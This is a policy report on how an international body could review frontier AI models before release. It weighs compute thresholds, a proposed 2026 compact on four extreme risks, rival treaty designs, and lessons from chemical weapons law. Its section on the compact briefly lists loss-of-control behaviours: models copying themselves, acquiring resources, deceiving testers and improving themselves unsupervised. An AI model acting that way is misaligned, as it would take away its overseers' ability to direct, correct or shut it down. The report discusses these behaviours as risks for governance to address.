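# Which catastrophic and cross-border risks an international reviewer of frontier AI should judge

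## What an international reviewer of frontier AI would have to decide

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and people use them almost everywhere. An international reviewer of frontier AI would be a body with the power to approve, delay or refuse such a model. None exists as of December 2026. Several proposals call for a two-stage approval, in which a developer would need consent from both its own country's regulator and the international reviewer before training or releasing a frontier model.

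The reviewer would judge only the hazards in its mandate, and national regulators would handle everything else. If the mandate covered too few hazards, a model could pass both national and international review and still endanger people in countries that had no say. If it covered too many, states would be giving a foreign body a veto over questions they regard as their own, and many would probably refuse to join.

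### Two approvals for one model

Regulators can step in before training, the months-long computation that produces a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed that developers first notify their government of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already require. Regulators can also step in before release, when they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the test results do not convince them. By then, however, the finished model is a digital file that a thief can copy, which is why *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) said that regulation may need to cover development as well as deployment.

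Neither work proposes a second approval. Belfield would leave permission to national regulators and have an international agency harmonise and monitor their rules. Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify states instead of models, and certified states would bar imports that embody AI from uncertified states. *Taking control* (2023) went further, proposing a global cap on the computing power used in training and requiring developers to provide evidence, before critical experiments, that the risk of extinction stays below an acceptable level. Two-stage approval falls somewhere between these proposals, because an international body reviews each model but the national regulator keeps its role.

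Trager and colleagues note that many projects in other industries need certificates from both a state and an internationally recognised body. But they also describe the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, which forbids jurisdictions to duplicate tests so that none can make the process more onerous or more political. This is a fair objection to two-stage approval, because an international reviewer that simply repeated the national regulator's work would add little but delay. The reviewer would be useful where the national regulator has a reason to be lenient, so its mandate should be narrow.

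A rough version of the national approval has appeared in the United States. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes its title from these events. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its label describes what happened better than the order's wording does. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a testing framework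 in August but had not released it by September, so the criteria were not public. In December American developers agreed with the administration to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

The international approval has no comparable backing. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a September appeal that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks United Nations members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker power than refusing a model. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker,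 2026) explains that the UN's two existing AI bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue, assess evidence and build agreement. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the United States did not join the appeal. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

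### Why the mandate needs a boundary

States disagree about what a good society looks like, and their laws differ accordingly. Trager and colleagues give the example of privacy, on which the European Union has gone further than the United States. They want national policy to keep reflecting such differences, and they seek common rules on threats to public safety, where states' interests overlap most. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly places privacy, bias and the distribution of gains and losses among the domestic questions, and proposes that an international organisation focus on systems that pose significant global risks. It acknowledges that identifying those systems will be difficult in practice.

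Discrimination shows why it often makes sense to leave a risk to domestic authorities. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants and the model marks down women, the authorities where the company operates can act against it under existing law. Consumer protection works in much the same way, since the regulator of the market where a misleading product is sold can order it off sale.

Employment is a harder case, because mass job losses could strike many countries at once. But each government can respond with its own taxes, benefits and labour law, whereas no domestic law can get rid of a virus released abroad. Under two-stage approval, a national regulator could still refuse a model over privacy or jobs, but the international reviewer could not refuse one on those grounds.

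The reviewer also has a political reason to keep its list of hazards short, because each added hazard is another ground for asking to look inside a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observes that consensus gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The US government already rejected the idea of a global governance framework for AI altogether in June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Trager and colleagues add that states might use such an organisation for political ends outside its mandate, or use its inspections to gain access to a developer's technology.

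### Hazards, thresholds and compute

An imaginary model that answers questions about dangerous viruses can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A hazard is a way a model could cause harm, in this case by helping someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* lists others, including exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control.

A capability threshold describes a level of ability that triggers safeguards, closer review or a halt once a model reaches it. For the virus model, the threshold might be the ability to "guide a person without laboratory training through every step of producing the virus." A severity threshold is an amount of harm above which a risk counts as catastrophic, such as 1,000 deaths. Testers can examine a model against the capability threshold, but they can't observe in a test the deaths it might cause. A reviewer therefore has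 to argue from what the model can do to how much harm would follow, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about that step.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If 5 in 100 novices complete the laboratory work with an ordinary internet search and 20 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 20 in 100 had completed it with the search alone, the uplift would be zero, even if the model's answers sounded expert.

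Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous questions to the virus model, the residual risk comes from the question that gets through, and from anyone who obtains a copy of the model and runs it without the filter. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul committed to identifying thresholds at which risks would be "severe without appropriate mitigations", as quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. A reviewer can use such a threshold to decide when to examine a model closely, but the decision to approve the model depends on the residual risk.

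Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield puts GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, from 2023, at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Governments have used compute as a proxy for danger because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. Belfield reported 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, while the campaign group ControlAI would require a training licence from 10²⁵. GPT-4 would therefore have needed a licence under ControlAI's proposal but would have fallen below the threshold Belfield reported.

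Training compute is a poor guide to danger over time. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of ten, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 10²⁵ and falls below the higher threshold, though it is just as capable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also points out that much of a system's ability now comes from the software and tools around the model and from the computing power used to run it, which a count of training operations leaves out.

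### Three senses of "cross-border"

In the plainest sense, the harm itself spreads. Someone releases an engineered virus in one country and travellers carry it to the next.

Risks also cross borders because the means of causing harm spread. A person in one country can use a model that runs on a server in another, or can download or steal the model file and run it locally. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more groups could use a frontier model than could build one. One government's decision can also affect access everywhere. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* how the American export controls of June 2026 made two American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A government that approves a model for online release likewise makes a decision that affects other countries.

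People also call a risk cross-border when one state's lax oversight exposes other states to harm. For example, a government might waive tests for hacking ability to attract a developer's investment, and attackers might then use the developer's model to break into hospital networks on another continent. Trager and colleagues fear that other states would respond by loosening their own rules, creating a race to the bottom.

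For defining a mandate, the useful sense of "cross-border" is harm that spreads to other states. A mandate based on remote access would cover nearly every online model, including harmless ones. Lax oversight explains why states might want international approval, but it is a regulator's failing, not a hazard posed by a model. The relevant border is that of the state that approved the model. If a man in Portugal poisons a Portuguese reservoir with help from a model that only the United States has approved, the harm has reached another state, even though it never leaves Portugal.

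A risk can be catastrophic without crossing any border. Suppose a country lets a model that was built there, and is available nowhere else, control the floodgates of a large dam far from its borders. The model opens them at the wrong moment and thousands of people downstream drown. The country that approved the model bears the whole loss, so its regulator already has strong reason to be careful, and a foreign veto would add little.

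Cross-border harm that isn't catastrophic is more common than catastrophic harm confined to one country. Trager and colleagues mention AI-assisted spear phishing, meaning fraudulent messages written to deceive a particular person, which can target people in any country. A gang that takes €300 from each of 50 people abroad has caused €15,000 of cross-border harm, which is a matter for the police. With ten million victims, the total would be €3 billion. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether its severity threshold applies to a single incident or to the sum of many.

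### Five tests for an entry in the treaty

The five tests below are this report's own, and no treaty or proposal sets them out in this form. A hazard on the list is usable in a treaty if it passes all five.

1. The entry fixes a level of severity. Without one, the reviewer's veto could grow to cover any harm at all.
2. The harm reaches states other than the one that approved the model. Otherwise the national regulator already answers to the people at risk.
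3. Someone other than the developer can test for it. The developer profits from a pass, and other states have no reason to take its word.
4. Testers can share the test without spreading the danger. A detailed examination in weapon-making can double as a set of instructions.
5. States can amend the entry as fast as the technology changes. An entry that fits this year's models may miss next year's.

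A hazard may be grave and still fail, because failing means that a treaty could not yet hold a reviewer or a developer to a clear rule about it.

A compute threshold, such as "any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP", can be used to decide which models go to the reviewer, but it cannot serve as one of the hazards the reviewer judges. Inspectors could check it against data-centre records and share their method freely. However, it does not describe a harm that could reach anyone or set an amount of harm, and it becomes outdated unless someone keeps updating the number.

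Independent testing has the widest support on paper of any requirement, but it is less developed in practice. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* calls for international limits that are "clear and verifiable", and the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports on their own models do not replace outside oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for governing frontier AI is much less worked out on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions than on other parts of the scheme, although everything else depends on them.

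Independent testing also conflicts with safe sharing, because outsiders need detail to check a result. Six governments and ten companies agreed in Paris on 9 November 2026 to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the governments and companies will publish only the "non-sensitive findings". That may leave plenty to publish from a test of hacking skill but little more than the verdict from a test of weapon-making, and a state that receives only the verdict has to trust whoever ran the test.

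Amendment is the least settled requirement. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, leaves open the rules for updating such a body's mandate. International standard-setting is slow, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. One option is to put the severity figure in the treaty itself, where only the member states could change it, and the capability thresholds in an annex that a technical committee could revise within months. Older treaties on weapons and health have comparable arrangements. States would then be agreeing to revisions before seeing them, and a government that already distrusts international oversight would have to decide how much of its veto to give to a committee.

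## The 2026 proposal for a compact on four extreme risks, and its rivals

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched *The Essential Convergence* (2026) in Geneva on 6 July. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, under which states would keep their own AI laws but share definitions and minimum safeguards for the most serious dangers. Its list of hazards might be a starting point for an international reviewer's mandate, because the group claims that the major powers have already begun to agree on it.

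### Four risks or two

The four risks on the list are cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and the irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Cyber escalation covers models that find software flaws and carry out multi-step attacks without human help. Biological and chemical uplift means that a model lowers the expertise a person needs to make a weapon. Loss of control includes models that copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers or improve themselves unsupervised, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026).

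It isn't clear that the compact would cover all four risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), from a foundation that co-hosted the launch, describes safeguards against only two "ultimate dangers", AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could permanently escape human control. But the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, speaks of four "ultimate risks" in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). If a model could shut down power grids but was no help with weapons and stayed under its operators' control, a reviewer could refuse it only under the list of four.

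The group also proposes an unusual standard for developers to meet. It asks for confidence that "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate", as quoted by Founding Fuel, rather than an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Epidemiologists reason similarly about outbreaks. If each escaped copy of a model makes half a further copy on average, the escape dies out, and if each makes two, it grows. The criterion suits self-copying software and contagious viruses, but it is little help in assessing a single attack on a chemical plant, which can kill thousands without spreading.

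The compact would have five parts:

- an accord that defines unacceptable AI systems;
- a protocol with common standards for managing the risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses;
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety standards before covering a developer;
- a "two-key launch system" for the most dangerous scientific models.

The launch system would require approval from both the developer and an independent overseer. A developer can already decline to release its own product, so in practice the system would add only one outside approval. Since the group does not want a central authority, the overseer could be a national one. A government eager to attract developers could then appoint a lenient overseer, which is the problem an international reviewer is supposed to solve.

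The group puts more weight on what it calls demand-side governance, in which countries that import AI set conditions for entering their markets. Brazil, for example, could refuse to let its hospitals buy a model without a safety certificate. Countries that build no frontier models would gain some influence this way, much as they would under the import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. But restricting market access is a weak defence against the risks the compact lists. If Brazil bars a model and someone in another country uses it to make a contagious virus, the virus can still reach Brazil.

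### What states have agreed to

As evidence of agreement, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, another co-host of the launch, reports that South Korea and Brazil have passed laws, the European Union and India have issued guidance, and China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks. Legislators in Washington and a dozen US states are debating thresholds and reporting rules. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

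The examples above are mostly shared vocabulary, along with some similar domestic rules. South Korea's law creates duties that companies owe to the South Korean government. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within about 72 hours, but it doesn't require them to notify foreign governments such as China's. An obligation between states would require one government to do something for another, such as admit its inspectors or pass on a warning. Only Bessent's protocol comes close to that, and it covers who may use a model, not which models are too dangerous to release.

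Some of the evidence is about individual organisations rather than states' commitments. The Emirati framework that the Centre describes belongs to the company G42, and one of the Chinese frameworks belongs to a research laboratory in Shanghai. The Centre also says that Brazil and South Korea have both legislated, but the Strategic Foresight Group's executive summary describes them as still "developing legislative approaches". The Centre is probably right about South Korea, since it names the act and its implementing decree.

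Governments also agree more about some hazards than others. According to the Centre, almost no government disputes the biological danger. It also lists loss of control among "the four risks nobody disputes", yet calls it the most debated of the four. The Brookings Institution was less hopeful about the same months in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Besides child safety, the AI talks that France led that summer centred on supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure. Of these, only incident sharing is clearly part of the compact.

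The best evidence for convergence is that Chinese standards, European law and American policy all favour some form of testing before release. The Centre writes that governments want these dangers "tested for, by someone, before a model ships". This wording leaves open whether developers could test their own models.

### Compute as the trigger for review

States come closest to agreeing on a numerical threshold when they measure training compute. South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, alongside a system's capability and its impact on society. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same figure. In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June that would set a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group uses these examples to derive a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, above which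 a model would get extra scrutiny.

The top of that band is ten times the bottom, so the states would still have to choose a threshold within it, and developers would have reason to prefer the higher figure.

The group would pair the compute figure with a second condition, that the model show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Before training, however, only the compute figure could trigger a review. The second condition could also exempt imitators. If one company releases a model that can design dangerous viruses and a competitor matches it six months later, the competitor's model would no longer be beyond the state of the art, though it would be just as dangerous and its safeguards might be worse. A treaty would do better to require review when a model meets either condition.

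The group accepts that states would need to revise the band as algorithms improve. It also wants the band to apply only to the four risks, so that a large training run doesn't become an excuse to regulate everything about a model.

### What rival proposals would judge

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to proposing an international reviewer with real power. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test frontier models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". That word would let the institutes act on a hazard nobody had foreseen. But a government deciding whether to join would want to know in advance what a foreign institute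 might find unacceptable, and it could not tell from the word alone.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes sorting AI into tiers of risk. The lowest tier would face no international rules, and riskier systems would need a licence. Developers could build still more dangerous systems only inside a joint international laboratory. States would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. A council would make political decisions and a separate commission would give scientific advice, which could make it harder for a government to present a commercial grievance as a safety finding. Even with these tiers, someone would have to list the hazards that make a risk extreme.

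The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, is concerned above all with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work there, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current, safe applications available. The agreement would limit the compute used in training, whereas the other proposals use compute to select models for review. Inspectors could check compliance with the limit without testing whether models can help make weapons, which matters a great deal when governments do not trust each other. However, the limit would also stop large models that might have turned out to be harmless.

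MIRI also published a draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft includes MIRI's best-guess numbers in the treaty text to make it feel concrete, although its notes cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which left such detail to arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear treaty's approach is better for a treaty meant to last, because changing a treaty's text takes far longer than changing a technical document. In the notes, MIRI also advises against smaller steps that would only keep open the option of a later shutdown. Someone who accepts that advice would find two-stage approval far too weak.

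The Global Call for AI Red Lines instead asks governments to prohibit specific things that AI should never do. Its supporters, more than 200 of whom signed at the launch in September 2025, wanted a political agreement by the end of 2026, but as of early December governments have not reached one. Examples of red lines include a model replicating itself and a model impersonating a human being. Impersonation fits poorly in a mandate for catastrophic risk because it includes cases such as a chatbot posing as a woman on a dating site, over which no other state needs a veto.

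Other writers focus more on how to get the United States and China to accept limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case depends on both claims, because restraint makes little sense for a government that cannot see whether its rival is cheating. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and says this effort needs the support of both powers.

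The compact offers a fairly definite list of risks but no central authority to apply it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give its institutes the power to stop a developer, but under an open-ended standard. A reviewer that could refuse a model only for named hazards would need both the compact's list and the treaty's power to stop developers.

### A short list or a long one

The case for a short list rests on what governments are willing to sign. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate. Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and supports the compact. He points to cooperation on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation, and to a recent United Nations convention against cybercrime. These examples show that hostile states can agree on narrow problems.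 They support a veto less well, since none gives an international body the power to stop a company from releasing a product.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is concerned with a wider set of dangers. He told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and warned of "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" threats to human rights. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what the technology must never do, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He also objected that "a handful of men" hold almost unlimited power over AI. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a September statement on recursive self-improvement, also includes systematic human rights violations among the crises that governments should prevent.

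A good reason to include rights in the mandate is that a national regulator cannot be relied on when its own government is the threat. A regulator may well act against a company whose model rejects female job applicants, but it is much less likely to act against a police ministry that uses a model to find and arrest the government's critics. Leaving rights to national authorities would leave those critics unprotected.

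Even so, a veto over frontier models is a poor tool for the job. A model that can read a million messages and pick out the angry ones can also sort a company's customer complaints. A reviewer that refused models with this ability would have to refuse nearly all of them, and the police ministry could manage with an older model anyway. The governments most likely to abuse AI in this way would also be among the least likely to join.

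Not everyone would use catastrophe to decide which AI issues need international governance. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives four reasons for states to govern an issue together: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to the laxest jurisdiction, unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for national rules to fit together. All four can apply to a harm that kills no one. The paper also acknowledges that international cooperation is complex and costly, and common standards or technical help for poorer regulators could address most of these problems. The four reasons don't by themselves justify letting an international body refuse a model.

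Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, offer a way to combine the two positions. They favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves room for more detailed agreements later. It would cover a wide range of issues but impose specific obligations only where states already converge. The treaty could then include human rights as a general duty and limit the reviewer's veto to a few hazards, such as biological weapons.

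This is probably the most workable answer, though it gives Türk's concerns weaker protection. Some binding law does cover rights separately. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a Council of Europe convention that creates a legal duty to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. The report names the European Union, the United States and Britain among the convention's endorsers, but not China, so the convention would not make up for the weaker protection everywhere.

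### Objections to any such body

The US government's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, poses a practical problem for two-stage approval, because the United States formally has no national approval stage for an international one to follow. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. It focuses on cybersecurity and rejects both mandatory licensing and preclearance. The US government is unlikely to make its companies seek an international reviewer's approval when it won't require them to seek its own.

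The government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI later that month showed that it would block a release when sufficiently alarmed, but it has continued to prefer voluntary arrangements. In October the White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and welcomes much of it, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

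Some Americans want firmer rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would license private organisations to check whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising bill so far, partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The bill would not require the government to approve each model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for countries to align their testing, which would make an international reviewer's work easier.

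A different objection is that reviewing models puts the effort in the wrong place. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could mean repairing the software hospitals rely on, or detecting a new virus early and having vaccines ready. Such measures help whichever model caused the harm, including a stolen model or one its developer never submitted for review.

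This is a strong argument for spending more on resilience, but a weaker one against having a reviewer. Hospitals need time to repair their software, and a reviewer can give them some by delaying a model skilled at hacking. Microsoft asks for both testing and resilience. The reviewer may only need to impose a temporary delay for hazards that society can adapt to, such as many cyberattacks. The power to refuse matters more for an irreversible loss of control, because it is harder to see what preparation would make up for that.

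### What a civilian mandate leaves out

Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI. The practical case for this is that military arms control is slow, while civilian industries already have international rules that governments can copy. A civilian scheme might also be a trial run for a military one. But armed forces create some of the risks that a mandate covering catastrophic harm would most naturally include.

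Nuclear war is the clearest example. Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) warns that AI could trigger one through a malfunction, or through malicious use of the systems that help commanders decide whether to launch. ICT4Peace places this danger under the compact's cyber risk and adds that AI may shorten the time people have to decide. Suppose an early-warning system mistakes sunlight on clouds for missiles, and a model summarises the data so confidently that the officer on duty stops checking. The model might have passed every test of its ability to help with hacking or weapon-making. The danger comes from where the armed forces use the model, so a reviewer that examines models before release would miss that danger even if its mandate included military AI.

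Armed forces can also train their own models. A government might build one to break into foreign power grids, and no civilian reviewer would see it. If someone then stole the model, criminals would have a tool that the reviewer would have barred any company from selling. A defence ministry can create a similar risk by buying an approved civilian model, removing its safeguards and training it further on classified material.

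Agreements on military AI are much less binding than the treaties proposed for civilian AI. Greminger recounts that the Netherlands and South Korea have led international consultations that produced declarations on keeping critical military technologies under human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats military decision-making and nuclear stability as part of the same problem as AI in biology and cyber operations, so assigning these areas to separate institutions would be awkward.

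Governments would also be tempted to misuse a military exemption. If civilian training runs needed international approval and military ones did not, a state could classify a run as military and later release a version of the model to the public. The treaty could close part of this loophole by requiring review of any model that reaches civilians, whoever trained it. It could also require states to declare every training run above the compute threshold, without letting inspectors see what a military model can do. But even from a bare declaration, rivals would learn how much computing power a state's armed forces were using, which many governments would want to keep secret.

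## How the chemical weapons and global health treaties define their scope

A mandate can name each hazard, as the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks does, or set a general standard, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does with the word "unacceptable". States faced the same choice with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, and the International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks. Both agreements combine a list with a general standard, but the list serves a different purpose in each.

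### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poisons according to what people intend to do with them. Under the definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, law enforcement, and peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine.

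Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but soldiers who load the same gas into bombs have made a chemical weapon. The condition about quantity matters when someone's stated purpose is hard to believe. For example, a cancer laboratory could plausibly say it has a few grams of nitrogen mustard for research, but not half a tonne.

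The criterion doesn't go out of date. If a chemist invents a new poison, the convention already forbids its use as a weapon. The convention has also come to cover users its negotiators did not have in mind. Its text never mentions terrorists, but the member states set up a working group on terrorism within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

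A purpose test would do much less for AI, because nearly all developers of frontier models intend them for permitted purposes. The danger comes from what other people do with the model, or from what the model does without instruction. The condition about type and quantity is more promising. A customer-service assistant doesn't need the ability to design viruses, so a reviewer could ask the developer to remove that ability or block access to it. A model for vaccine researchers might need it, and the reviewer would then have to ask who may use the model.

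### Three schedules and their quantities

Inspectors can't establish what the owner of every chemical plant intends, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* says that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin, VX and ricin, which have been used or developed as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

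The Chemical Weapons Convention allows limited use of even the most dangerous chemicals it covers, which are listed in Schedule 1. A country may hold up to one tonne of them in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Most production has to take place at a single small facility that inspectors monitor. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare its production.

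For other chemicals, a plant's duties depend on how much it handles in a year. The British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives these thresholds:

| Category | The plant must file its own declaration above | The OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
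| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The last row is useful because it covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but have the equipment and skills to make them. A compute threshold for declaring training runs would do the same for AI.

An AI reviewer could also restrict who may use a model, as the Schedule 1 rules do for sarin. If it could only approve or refuse models, it would have to make one that can design viruses available to everyone or to no one. Under a rule like the one for sarin, a few approved laboratories could use that model under inspection.

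### Changing the schedules

The main text of the convention is very hard to change. *Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a third of the member states to support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

The schedules have a simpler procedure:

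1. A member state sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends approval and no state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
4. The change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces the approval.

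An uncontested change to the schedules therefore takes about a year. If a state objects, the conference of all the members decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. One state can therefore delay a change to the schedules but can't block it alone, whereas a single vote against an amendment to the main text defeats it.

States can use the same procedure for other technical rules. The OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes a change to the inspection annex that took effect in October 1999. The change waived the requirement to give 30 days' notice before sending tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, abroad for medical or diagnostic use. The schedules did not change for 23 years.

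### How Novichok was added

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to Kelle, the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but found no information they could verify. On 4 March 2018, someone used one in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second poisoning nearby, on 30 June, led to a woman's death.

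Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Governments began calling for a change to the schedules in April but did not fully appreciate that a member state had to propose it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October. The Executive Council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without opposing it.

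Russia had meanwhile proposed five additions of its own. The council rejected the package, largely because one addition did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. In April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the full conference. Russia then dropped the disputed addition, and the conference adopted everything else by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its alternative proposal.

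The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was 600 days after the joint proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. An uncontested change would have taken about a year from the proposal, so the objections added roughly eight months. Such a wait is tolerable for chemical weapons because using a new poison is illegal even before it is listed. But a reviewer that could refuse a model only for listed hazards could not refuse one for a new hazard until the list was updated.

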